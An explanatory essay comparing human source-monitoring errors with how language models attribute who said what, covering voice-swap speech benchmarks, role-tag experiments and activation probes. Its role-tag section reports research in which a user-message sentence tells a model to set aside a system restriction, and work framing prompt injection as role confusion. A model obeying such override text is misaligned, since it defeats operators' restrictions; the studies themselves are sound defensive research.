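# How well language models keep track of who said what and where a claim came from

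## How people track the source of a memory, and what a language model has to go on

Source monitoring is working out where a piece of information came from: who said it, which document it was in, or whether one thought of it oneself. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists have a theory of how people do it and have run many experiments in which people get it wrong.

The same problem arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A model draws on instructions, a user's messages, web pages and its own earlier output, as well as what it learned in training. It can get the content right but the source wrong, for example by crediting the user with a remark from a web page or citing a paper for a claim it learned elsewhere. Psychologists who study memory have names for such errors and a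 way to measure them. It is less clear how well their research explains a model's errors, because a model's situation differs from a person's in some important ways.

### The source monitoring framework

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of how people track the source of a memory. It builds on work by Johnson and Raye (1981) about how people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Its central claim is that a memory has no label that gives its origin, so a person has to infer the origin from what the memory is like.

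*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the traits that serve as evidence of a memory's source: details of place and time, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotional tone, and traces of one's own mental work, such as the effort of reasoning something out. Someone who remembers how a news story sounded, but no pictures, will probably conclude that it came from the radio rather than television. Most such judgements are quick, but some are deliberate and bring in other knowledge, as when a train ticket persuades someone that they really did make a trip.

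If this is right, people should mix up sources when the memories from them are similar. Garrison and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were later more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

Garrison and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea on 45 adults, using familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the participants saw or heard both words, and sometimes they got only the first and had to supply the second. They then said the pair aloud or went through it silently. At test they judged whether the second word had come from outside, had come from their own heads, or had not come up at all. They did worse with heard words than with printed ones, as the framework predicts, because a heard word is more like inner speech.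 They were also more accurate after saying the pair aloud than after going through it silently, though the framework had made no firm prediction about this.

*Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* divides source monitoring into three kinds, according to what a person has to tell apart. In external source monitoring, the person distinguishes between two outside sources, such as two speakers. In reality monitoring, they distinguish something that came from outside from something they produced themselves. In internal source monitoring, they distinguish between two things they produced themselves, such as a word they spoke and a word they only imagined.

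### How people get the source wrong

The simplest error is source confusion, which means mistaking one outside source for another. After a long meeting, for example, someone may remember an objection but credit it to the wrong colleague. The classic experiment is called "Who said what?". As *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* describes it, participants watch eight people make a series of comments, with instructions only to form impressions of them. They then take a surprise test in which they match each comment to a photograph of its speaker. With 24 comments or more, they make many mistakes, and they tend to confuse speakers whom they have put in the same category, such as one woman with another.

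*The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization* scores misattributions by counting errors within a category separately from errors between categories and correcting for base rates. Suppose the speakers are four women and four men. Someone who misattributes a woman's comment at random has three wrong women and four wrong men to choose from, so about 43 percent of such errors would fall within the category by chance. A higher share means that the participant remembered part of the source, the kind of person who spoke, but forgot which individual it was.

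Cryptomnesia is a failure of reality monitoring in which someone mistakes another person's idea for their own. For example, a colleague might propose a plan as new when somebody else suggested it last week. Brown and Murphy studied cryptomnesia in a 1989 laboratory experiment, which is summarised in a book passage on The Marginalian (2014). Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and after that to produce new ones that nobody had given. In the recall task, 75 percent of participants gave at least one plagiarised item, and 70 percent did so when asked for new examples. Nearly all of these items came from other students. The error rate per answer was much lower than the share of participants who plagiarised, at between about 3 and 9 percent.

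In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out that the design was also limited because it asked people only for their own ideas. It could detect when people claimed someone else's idea, but not when they credited their own idea to someone else. When Hollins, Lange and colleagues had people work in pairs and recall their partner's ideas as well, participants gave away their own ideas more often than they claimed their partner's. Garrison and colleagues found the same tendency with word pairs, where participants more often misjudged an imagined word as perceived than the reverse. The popular view that people mainly misremember other people's ideas as their own is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

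People are much more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own after they have worked on improving it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked groups of students to invent uses for objects such as a brick, and then to write down three improvements to some of the group's ideas. A week later the students tried to list their own ideas. On average they claimed about 1.4 of other people's ideas from each set they had improved, against 0.3 from the set they had left alone. Picturing an idea without improving it made no significant difference. It did not matter whether the students had improved the idea for their own use or for an older adult's, which counts against the explanation that improved ideas feel more personal. Perfect and Stark favour the view that improving an idea leaves the same traces of mental work as inventing it.

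Source amnesia is remembering a fact but forgetting where one learned it. An encyclopedia.com article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the harmless everyday example of telling a joke to the person one heard it from. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, studied the severe form in eight patients with memory disorders. Two experimenters asked questions, such as what job Bob Hope's father had, and then supplied answers they had made up ("fireman"). After one or four further questions, one of them asked again. Because the answers were made up, a patient who answered correctly could only have learned the answer in that room. Yet for nearly 40 percent of the correct answers, the patients did not recollect that either experimenter had told them. Usually they said they had guessed or worked it out. In 30 percent of these cases they invented a source,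 like the patient who recalled that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had read it in a newspaper article.

Schacter and colleagues distinguish this from source forgetting, another name for source confusion, where a person knows that one of the two experimenters supplied the fact but picks the wrong one. Healthy students tested a week later often made this mistake, but they rarely forgot that the fact came from one of the experimenters, even when they recalled no more facts than the patients had. The distinction is useful for models too, because crediting the wrong one of two documents is a different failure from presenting a document's content as common knowledge.

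Source guessing is attributing a statement to whichever source seems most likely to have made it. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. The reader can decide this without remembering where they read it. The guess will usually be right if newspapers keep to their politics, but it will be wrong when a source says something out of character. People also seem to guess based on how much each person has contributed. Hollins and colleagues discuss experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) in which error rates varied with group size. Participants who had contributed a larger share of the ideas claimed more of other people's ideas as their own and credited fewer of their own to others, as one would expect if people who are unsure guess whoever talked the most.

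### What a language model receives

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. For each answer, it has one sequence of tokens, called the context, which includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that a search has returned. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles this sequence, runs the model's tools and stores its memory. In the standard design, no separate input records who wrote each part of the context.

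A language model has to identify sources from the text in its context. The most systematic source labels are role tags, which mark whether the text that follows comes from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers usually reserve special tokens for these tags, which users cannot ordinarily produce by typing, and train the model on conversations that contain them. But a single role tag can cover text from several sources. A user may paste an email thread among five people into one turn, and one tool result may contain ten web pages. Within a turn, the only source labels are ordinary text, such as a name followed by a colon or a title at the top of a page. Anyone who can add text to the context can write such a label, so it may be false.

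The model receives its own words the same way it receives other text, as tokens in the sequence. Each token it produces goes at the end, and the model predicts the next one from the whole sequence. Before answering, many models also write a reasoning trace for their own use, which becomes part of the sequence too. Some harnesses remove the trace before the next turn, so the model then has its earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it.

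Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training text changes the weights slightly to make that text more predictable, and the changes from an enormous number of texts accumulate in the same weights. Training does not record which text contributed which fact. A model can learn that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, but it learns this from texts that mention it, as it learns other facts, and can get it wrong in the same way.

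Information in a model's context can contradict what is stored in its weights, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. For example, a document in the context may name a town's new mayor while the weights still hold the old one's name. Whichever name the model gives, nothing in the answer shows whether it came from the document or the weights.

| Human error | Everyday case | Model counterpart | What the model has to go on |
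|---|---|---|---|
| Source confusion (external source monitoring) | Crediting one colleague with another's objection | Crediting one speaker or document with the words of another | Names, titles and position in the context |
| Cryptomnesia (reality monitoring) | Proposing a colleague's plan as one's own | Treating a user's or a document's words as its own | Role tags; resemblance to its own writing |
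| Giving an idea away (reality monitoring) | Thanking a colleague for one's own suggestion | Treating its own earlier words as the user's | Role tags; resemblance to its own writing |
| Confusing thought with speech (internal source monitoring) | Believing that one sent a reply one only composed mentally | Treating a point from its reasoning trace as something it has already told the user | Markers around the trace, if the harness kept it |
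| Source amnesia | Telling a joke to the person one heard it from | Stating a fact with no source, or with an invented one | The text itself, if the fact was in the context; no record, if it came from training |
| Source guessing | Assuming that a left-wing claim came from a left-wing paper | Naming the speaker or author who would typically say such a thing | Associations from training |

### Where the comparison is weak

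The comparison with human memory works least well for material in the model's context. A person trying to recall who raised an objection has only memory to consult, while a model usually has the equivalent of a transcript. The computation behind each new token can draw on both the original sentence and the name or tag that often appears beside it. So when a model misattributes a line that is still in its context with the label intact, the error is closer to careless reading than to forgetting, and an explanation needs to account for why the label made so little difference.

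The comparison is closer for parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training, though people still do somewhat better. Someone who has forgotten where they learned a fact may still remember something about the occasion, such as the room or the tone of voice. A model's weights hold no comparable record, and the model cannot reread its training texts. When asked where it learned something, it can at best guess the source from what it has learned about where such claims tend to appear. A search tool does not fully solve this, because the page it finds to support a claim may not be one the model learned it from.

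People can use traces of mental effort for reality monitoring (telling what they thought up from what they perceived), since inventing a word leaves a trace that hearing it does not. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps no such trace. Given the same preceding text, it computes the same internal state for a sentence whether it generated the sentence or the harness inserted it, apart from tiny rounding differences. The remaining evidence is the role tag and the text itself, including how closely the text matches what the model would have written.

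### Measuring source memory

A test of source memory has to ask for the source. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave a memory experiment from 1975 to Mistral 7B, a small model for its time. The model received sixteen words in batches of four, each paired with a word that either rhymed with it or was related in meaning, and then had to recall the words from new cues. For words learned with a related partner, new cues that were also related in meaning worked about as well as they do for people (49 percent against 52). Rhyming cues worked far worse, at 11 percent against 45. In many of the failures, the model produced a word that was strongly associated with the cue but was not on the list. Chauvet takes the results to mean that language models have little or no ability to identify the source of what they remember.

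That goes beyond the data, because the experiment included no questions about where a word came from. The model had also failed to supply correct rhymes when Chauvet was preparing the materials, which is a simpler explanation for the weak rhyming cues. The stray words do suggest that associations from training can override a list that is still in the chat, at least in a small model from 2023.

Psychologists score memory for content separately from memory for its source. Item accuracy is how often the content is right, and source accuracy is how often the source is right when the content is right. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* illustrates the difference with a diner who remembers a dish but must also remember the restaurant to eat it again. If a system recalls 90 of 100 statements correctly and names the right speaker for 63 of those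 90, its item accuracy is 90 percent and its source accuracy is 70 percent. Reporting only the 63 fully correct answers would hide whether the errors were mostly in the content or the source.

The gap between the two scores can be very wide. Schacter and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment by Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill, who showed college students photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later the students picked out the faces they had seen 96 percent of the time and named the right room 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 on either test. The 58 flatters them. *Source memory for advertisements* refers to formal models that separate true source memory from guessing, and in the simplest version of such a model a person remembers the source with probability *s* and otherwise guesses correctly with probability *g*:

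source accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

If accuracy is 0.58 and *g* is 0.5, then *s* is 0.16. On these assumptions, the students really remembered the room for about one face in six.

Guesses about the source are also biased. In the experiment of Schacter and colleagues, when patients recalled that one of the two experimenters had told them an answer, they named the right one 74 percent of the time if the same person was asking again, and 42 percent of the time if the other person was. Schacter and colleagues attribute the difference to a habit of naming whoever was asking. A patient who always did this would score 100 percent when the same person asked and zero when the other person did, while knowing nothing about the source.

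Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two sources apart from the lean towards one of them. It calls the first sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), and the second response bias. Suppose the task is to decide whether the user or the model wrote each sentence in a transcript. Let *H* be the share of the user's sentences that a system labels "user", and *F* the share of the model's sentences that it also labels "user". Then

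d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. A d′ of zero means that the system cannot tell the sources apart. A *c* of zero means no lean, and here a negative *c* means a lean towards "user".

Take two invented systems and a transcript with 100 sentences from each source.

| | System A | System B |
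|---|---|---|
| User's sentences labelled "user" | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Model's sentences labelled "user" | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 2.11 |
| Bias *c* | 0.00 | −0.70 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B is better at telling the sources apart. It loses that advantage because it answers "user" too readily. Without this bias, and with the same sensitivity, B would score about 85 percent. The bias also makes B's accuracy depend on how much of the text each source wrote. In a long agent run where the model wrote nine sentences in ten, A would still score 80 percent, but B would drop to 67. If the user had written nine in ten, B would score 93.

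The choice of denominator also matters, as Hollins and colleagues note about plagiarism research. System B attributes 36 percent of the model's sentences to the user. Of the 132 sentences it labels "user", 36 are mislabeled, or 27 percent. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between two experiments means little unless both use the same denominator. When a system produces a graded score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report AUC, which measures how well the score separates two classes regardless of where the cutoff is set. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

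### Three views of why models misattribute

The framework attributes most of people's source errors to inference from imperfect evidence. One view is that language models make errors in much the same way, by using style and plausibility to assign a sentence to whoever would typically have written it. If so, they should make many more errors when a speaker says something out of character, even when the words are clearly labelled. Another view is that a model's internal activations encode the right source but its answer doesn't reflect it. In that case, a suitable instrument should find the right source in the activations even when the model has just given the wrong one. Or the fault may lie mainly outside the model, in a harness that drops labels, merges turns or summarises a long conversation before the model runs. Most of the errors should then disappear once the model receives the full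 text with every label in place. All three explanations could be true of different cases, and a single wrong attribution rarely shows which one applies.

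## The view that models judge the source by style and plausibility

In a standard experiment on source guessing, people listen to a doctor and a lawyer, who each make some statements that suit a doctor and some that suit a lawyer. Later the listeners see the statements mixed with new ones and say whether each came from the doctor, the lawyer or neither. They do better when a statement suits the speaker's profession. Psychologists who fit statistical models to the answers attribute much of this advantage to listeners who don't remember who spoke and tend to guess the profession that suits the statement.

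Suppose a listener remembers who made 40 percent of the statements and guesses the rest from the speakers' professions. The listener will be right about every statement that fits its speaker's profession and about 40 percent of those that don't, so only the statements that don't fit show how much the listener remembers.

People don't seem to guess this way as a deliberate policy, such as relying on professions to make up for sources they expect to forget. In *Metamemory expectancy illusion and schema-consistent guessing in source monitoring*, Schaper, Kuhlmann and Bayen found that people's beliefs about their own source memory did not predict their guesses, even when the experimenters manipulated those beliefs. In *Schematic knowledge changes what judgments of learning predict in a source memory task*, participants who knew the speakers' professions before hearing the statements made fewer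 misattributions than those who learned them afterwards. Perhaps a listener who already knows that the speaker is a lawyer notices when she says something medical.

Associations of this kind help a language model predict text. A model that has learned what doctors, lawyers, users and assistants tend to say can better predict their next words, and it can use the same knowledge to infer the speaker from the words. The contentious claim is that a model relies on these associations even when it has better evidence, such as a name beside the line. In ordinary text, the name and the words nearly always indicate the same speaker, so a model that relied on the words would do about as well in training as one that relied on the name. Training would therefore do little to make the model favor the name.

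A short calculation shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose that a sentence is 20 times as likely to come from a lawyer as from a doctor, that the transcript credits it to the doctor, and that such labels are right 999 times in 1,000. If the two speakers talk equally often,

odds of doctor to lawyer = (1 / 20) × (999 / 1) ≈ 50 to 1

A model that names the lawyer despite the label gives it far too little weight. Researchers can look for this error by making the most plausible source differ from the one the evidence supports. This is easiest with recorded speech, because they can change who says a line without changing its words.

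### Swapping the voices

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, built a benchmark on this principle for speech language models, which take audio as input. HEAR has 2,395 multiple-choice questions about 887 clips from meetings and online videos. The clips last about 93 seconds and have four speakers on average. Some questions test little more than hearing, for example whether the model can count the speakers or tell when a given voice is present. In others, the model must match a quotation to one of five voice samples, or a voice sample to one of five quotations. The remaining 1,160 questions require some reasoning about who said what. For identity questions, the model must pick which of five options came from the same person as a given line. Others cover the order of people's remarks or how many speakers used a certain word.

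These reasoning questions come in pairs. For each original clip, the researchers made a copy in which one utterance is re-spoken in another speaker's voice. The words and their order stay the same, but the right answer changes. Suppose someone says they want an apple, and the question asks what else this person said. A reader of the transcript would probably choose "It tastes so sweet." If another voice speaks that line in the copy, the reader would still choose it but would now be wrong. Human annotators checked that each new voice sounded like the intended speaker and had no obvious flaws.

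A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly:

paired score = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *c̃*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *c*ᵢ is 1 if the model is right about the original clip in pair *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and *c̃*ᵢ is the same for the copy. A model that makes no use of the voices in effect receives the same transcript twice, so if it answers consistently, it gives the same answer both times. Since the two right answers differ, at least one of its answers is wrong. The product is therefore zero for every pair, and the score is zero. Random guessing scores slightly higher, at 1/5 × 1/5 = 4 percent, because both guesses are sometimes right by chance.

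Lee and colleagues tested 20 models. The strongest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 96.2 percent of identity questions correctly but scored 47.6 percent on the pairs. The 96.2 percent figure must cover only the original clips. If it included the copies, at most 7.6 percent of pairs could contain an error, and the paired score would be at least 92.4 percent. Gemini was therefore right on between 47.6 and 51.4 percent of the copies.

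| Model | Matching a quotation to a voice | Identity, original clips | Identity, pairs | Order of remarks, pairs | Counting and ranking, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 96.2% | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 91.9% | 40.5% | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o audio | 60.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 41.0% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 22.1% |
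| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 26.1% | 59.5% | 8.6% | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| A2R (Qwen3-Omni after training) | 80.1% | 91.6% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 47.4% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Step-Audio-R1, an open model, answered 71.4 percent of identity questions correctly on the original clips, even though it did only slightly better than chance at identifying when a given voice was present or when the speaker changed. Its paired score of 5.4 percent suggests that it based nearly all of those correct answers on what people said. This is much like a person guessing from plausibility because they don't remember the speaker, and the model could do it without ignoring any evidence it has.

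Gemini provides better evidence for the view. It matched quotations to voices 94 percent of the time, so it can usually identify speakers by voice. But when the voice indicated one speaker and the conversation suggested another, it got about half the answers wrong. We would expect this from a model that gives plausibility too much weight even when the voice is available.

The formula for guessing from the previous section roughly estimates how much each model relies on voices. Suppose a model answers a share *s* of the questions by voice and the rest by plausibility, and that plausibility gives the right answer for a share *g* of the original clips. Answering by plausibility cannot get both halves of a pair right, so *s* is roughly the paired score. For Gemini on the identity questions, *s* is 0.48, and its accuracy of 0.962 on the original clips implies that *g* is 0.93. For GPT-4o audio,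 *s* is 0.16 and *g* is 0.76. On these assumptions, a model with a better grasp of conversation can score higher on ordinary recordings without being any better at telling voices apart.

The same results also limit how far this view can be right. A model that ignored voices would have no way to treat the originals and the copies differently, so if it was right about 96.2 percent of the originals, it could be right about at most 3.8 percent of the copies, even if it answered with some randomness. Gemini was right about roughly half of the copies, so it clearly uses voices, though less than it should.

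It is hard to say how much less, because a cloned voice may be harder to recognise than a real one. If so, part of Gemini's drop in accuracy comes from failing to recognise the voice. Researchers could measure this by having a clone of the *original* speaker's voice re-speak the line. The right answer would stay the same, so any drop in accuracy would be due to the cloning. Without such a control, the best evidence that the cloned versions can be answered correctly is that another model does much better on them.

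### Training a model to use voices

That model is A2R (Attribution-to-Reasoning), which Lee and colleagues made by training Qwen3-Omni Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They started with 5,242 clips of real conversation and used voice cloning to make 14,180 altered versions in which a different speaker says one of the lines. They then wrote about 60,000 questions on the original and altered clips. A model that relies on the words alone will keep getting one version or the other wrong, so it has to use the voices to do well in this training.

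A2R first writes a transcript with tags such as "Speaker 1", then reasons from the transcript, and then answers. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning. For each question the model produces four responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

*R* = 1.0 × answer + 0.2 × format + 0.5 × attribution + 0.5 × speaker count + 0.5 × speaker order

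The attribution term measures how well the transcript assigns words to speakers. The speaker-order term is the length of the longest sequence of turns that the predicted and true transcripts share in the same order, divided by the number of turns in the longer transcript. If a conversation has five turns and the model assigns one to the wrong speaker, this term is usually 0.8. The three transcript terms have a combined weight of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the final answer, so a response with the right answer but a muddled transcript loses much of the possible reward.

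Training raised the model's paired score on identity questions from 8.6 to 70.8 percent, well above Gemini's 47.6. Gemini remained better at matching quotations to voices and on the benchmark as a whole. A2R also improved on tests it had not trained for. In one of them, two people state their preferences, and then one of them asks a question such as "What is my favorite city?" Only the voice shows who is asking, so guessing between the two stated preferences would score 50 percent. The base model scored 61.3 percent and A2R scored 97.7.

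A2R does not seem to have relied on spotting cloned speech, which would be a useful clue that somebody had moved a line. The researchers used different cloning software for the training data and the benchmark, and the gains held up with real voices. On 50 of the favourite-city conversations, re-recorded by people, the base model scored 50 percent and A2R scored 98. Scores fell slightly on most of the general voice-assistant tests, including a drop from 80.8 to 76.9 percent on a test of spoken knowledge questions.

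Much of A2R's success probably came from learning to tell voices apart, because the base model was close to chance at matching quotations to voices. Lee and colleagues also trained a version without the voice-swapped clips, which in a single training run got 43 percent of all reasoning pairs right, compared with 60 percent with the swaps. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at attribution, and the swaps, which directly penalise judging by plausibility, added 17 points. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the model kept track of speakers with vague descriptions such as "high pitch" and did worse.

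### When the label is written down

The view that models judge by plausibility is easier to support with speech than with written text. To attribute a line in a recording, a model must match the voice to one it heard earlier, whereas a written transcript usually gives the speaker's name next to the line. A model that guesses when the audio is hard to hear might still read a name correctly. A later section covers accuracy on written transcripts.

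If models go by role tags, moving the same words to a different role should change what they do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to rank the system's instructions above the user's. The system prompt set a restriction, such as giving no specific investment advice, and the user asked for something it ruled out. An extra sentence told the model to set the restriction aside. The model should follow that sentence when it is in the system prompt, which set the restriction, and ignore it when it is in the user's message. Before the training, the model refused 100 percent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 percent when it was in the system prompt. After the training, the sentence's role made almost no difference, and the figures were 99.8 and 99.2 percent.

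Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on examples in which the user's message could be read either as a request or as material to work on. For example, the system prompt asks the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". The model learned to do this well, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its replies stayed largely the same. It seemed to have learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever role they appear in.

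This is a written counterpart of guessing by profession, and it naturally results from training data in which each role always does the same kind of thing. When the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, this shortcut became useless, and the model instead began treating whatever came nearest the beginning of the text as the instruction. A few harmless general sentences disrupted its behaviour much more when placed before the main instruction than after it. Blank filler had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, so distance from the beginning was enough to cause the problem.

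Wang and colleagues suspect that the markers between roles are too weak a signal. Models see few of them in their initial training, whereas they are already very good at identifying the first tokens of a text. Some researchers have responded with architectures that mark the source of every token. The second shortcut also shows that models don't rely on style and plausibility alone, since a token's position is unrelated to how it sounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports the view more directly. In its measurements of models' internal activations, the role a model perceives follows the style of a text more than its tag.

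*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Six models from 2024 received one formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences in one and fewer than five in the other. Given a single rule, the models followed it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed only the system's rule in 10 to 46 percent of replies, depending on the model. The models also preferred some rules to others. When both rules were in one message, all six favoured lowercase over capitals.

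Written labels worked much better than roles. When Geng and colleagues named the rules in the text and told Llama 3.1 70B which one had priority, its compliance with that rule rose from 14 percent to as much as 80 percent.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these influences in 14 open models by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and varying its position, its role and the written label that named its source. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent when both were in the same message, but in 23 to 63 percent when they were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's policy placed first did worse in the system role than as labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 points in every model.

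These results show that role tags often have little influence on which instructions a model follows, but they are weaker evidence about attribution. A model might correctly attribute a rule to the system and still follow the user because the user spoke last. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank roles, were exceptions and mostly followed the developer's message in tests by Laddha and colleagues.

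Some of the best evidence that tags matter comes from Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory. They counted a success only when the model explicitly rejected the claim. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these placements raised the success rate significantly, by 23 to 93 points.

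Repetition could account for some of that, since the baseline has no second copy, but it cannot explain the differences between roles. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim in the baseline, but rejected it 60 percent of the time when the copy came from the user and 3 percent of the time when the same copy came from a tool. If models attended only to how a text sounds, the last two figures should be about equal. Each combination used only 30 problems, however, and the tag may have had so much influence here because a bare sum has little style to compete with it.

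## The view that models register the source but do not report it

A model that rejects a false sum from a user far more often than the same sum from a tool must process the two differently. Models may therefore often keep track of sources but misreport them. On this view, a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token as it processes a text) encode the right source even when its answer names the wrong one.

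There are good reasons to expect that a model could distinguish its sources internally and still report them badly. To answer from a document, a model has to find the relevant words and carry them forward, whereas to answer from memory it has to draw on its weights. These are different computations, so they should leave different traces. But if a user then asks where the answer came from, the model generates the reply as it would any other text. Training on human writing teaches it what kind of source people tend to give for a claim, and little in that training would make the reply match the computation behind the answer.

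### Reading a source from activations

A transformer has a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a vector of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property from one of these vectors. To train one, researchers collect vectors from examples whose label they already know, such as 0 for "answered from the document" and 1 for "answered from memory". The probe computes

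*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the vector, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the memory examples and close to 0 for the others. The model itself doesn't change. The researchers then try the probe on new examples.

If the probe does well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label. However, the probe may have picked up something that only accompanies the label. For example, if all the memory questions were about capital cities, it could succeed by detecting capital cities. Its success also does not show that the model uses the same information.

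Even a very accurate probe might not support this view. Suppose a model names the source of 1,000 answers and gets 40 wrong. A probe that is right 95 percent of the time would get 50 wrong, possibly including all 40 that the model got wrong. Support for the view depends on how often the probe is right about the answers that the model misattributed.

### Telling the document from memory

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the context or from parametric knowledge. They built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source can supply each answer. Many earlier researchers had instead planted a false statement in the context and inferred the source from the answer, which confuses where an answer comes from with how a model settles a conflict between sources.

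They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, pick out up to three names in each passage. They then used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model under study could produce each name without the passage, and classed the name as known if it succeeded at least once. They deleted every mention of a known name from its passage, so the model had to recall it. If the name was unknown, they left it in and deleted a different one, so that both kinds of passage had a gap. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The river is called", which the model had to complete. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

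The main probe takes a weighted average of the activations across layers. Its macro-F1, which was close to accuracy here, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68. The wording therefore partly predicts the label, but the activations contain much more information about it.

The probe also worked on questions from other datasets without further training. It classified 92 to almost 100 percent of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, and 96 to almost 100 percent on WebQuestions, where there is no passage. A probe could reach those figures just by detecting whether there was a passage, so Brink and colleagues also paired irrelevant passages with questions that a model could answer unaided. The probe still classed 92 percent of those answers as coming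 from memory.

A harder test used irrelevant passages that happened to contain the answer. The main probe's score fell to 0.72, and a non-linear probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. This suggests that the probes partly detect whether the answer's words occur in the text, though some of the drop may be because the model did copy the answer from such a passage. The main probe also did worse when a false statement in the context contradicted the model's knowledge, scoring 0.77 to 0.81, but it still beat an earlier probe that had been trained on such conflicts.

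When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, the probe classed 87 percent of answers as coming from the passage. Users would most like to know the source in this case, but nobody has an independent label to check the probe against.

Brink and colleagues found that models made more errors when the probe indicated they were using the wrong source than when it indicated the appropriate one. The error rate was up to about 70 percent higher when a model needed its memory but seemed to use an irrelevant passage, and about 30 percent higher when it needed the passage but seemed to use its memory. These are relative increases, so a 70 percent rise would take an error rate of 30 percent to 51 percent.

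The first figure is surprisingly low, because an answer that really came from an irrelevant passage should nearly always be wrong. Either errors were common even when the model used the right source, or the probe misclassified some answers. Either way, the probe is a poor error detector on its own.

AttriWiki is good evidence that activations encode the source of an answer, at least when only one source is available. But the models were not asked to name their source in the main experiments, so the results don't show whether the models' reports would match what their activations encode.

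### Comparing activations with and without the document

Search tools often return pages that were in a model's training data, so the document and the memory agree and the answer's wording reveals nothing about which one produced it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, approach this problem with a method they call Computational Reality Monitoring, after reality monitoring in people. They run the model once with the document and once without it, and compare the activations at the last token. For each layer *l* they compute

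*s*ₗ = (*h*ₗ,with − *h*ₗ,without) · *v*ₗ

The difference in brackets is the shift that the document causes. The vector *v*ₗ, learned from 100 passages, is the direction along which these shifts vary most. The number *s*ₗ is the size of the shift in that direction. For example, if activations had only two dimensions, the shift was (3, 1) and the direction was (0.8, 0.6), *s*ₗ would be 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. A classifier combines the *s*ₗ values of 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model.

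On nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. The best of three baselines based on likelihood, a measure of how predictable the passage is to the model, scored 0.55 to 0.60. Measures that compared the model's outputs with and without the document also did little better than chance, and adding them to the activations barely changed the results. One would expect this pattern if a model's activations held information that its outputs did not.

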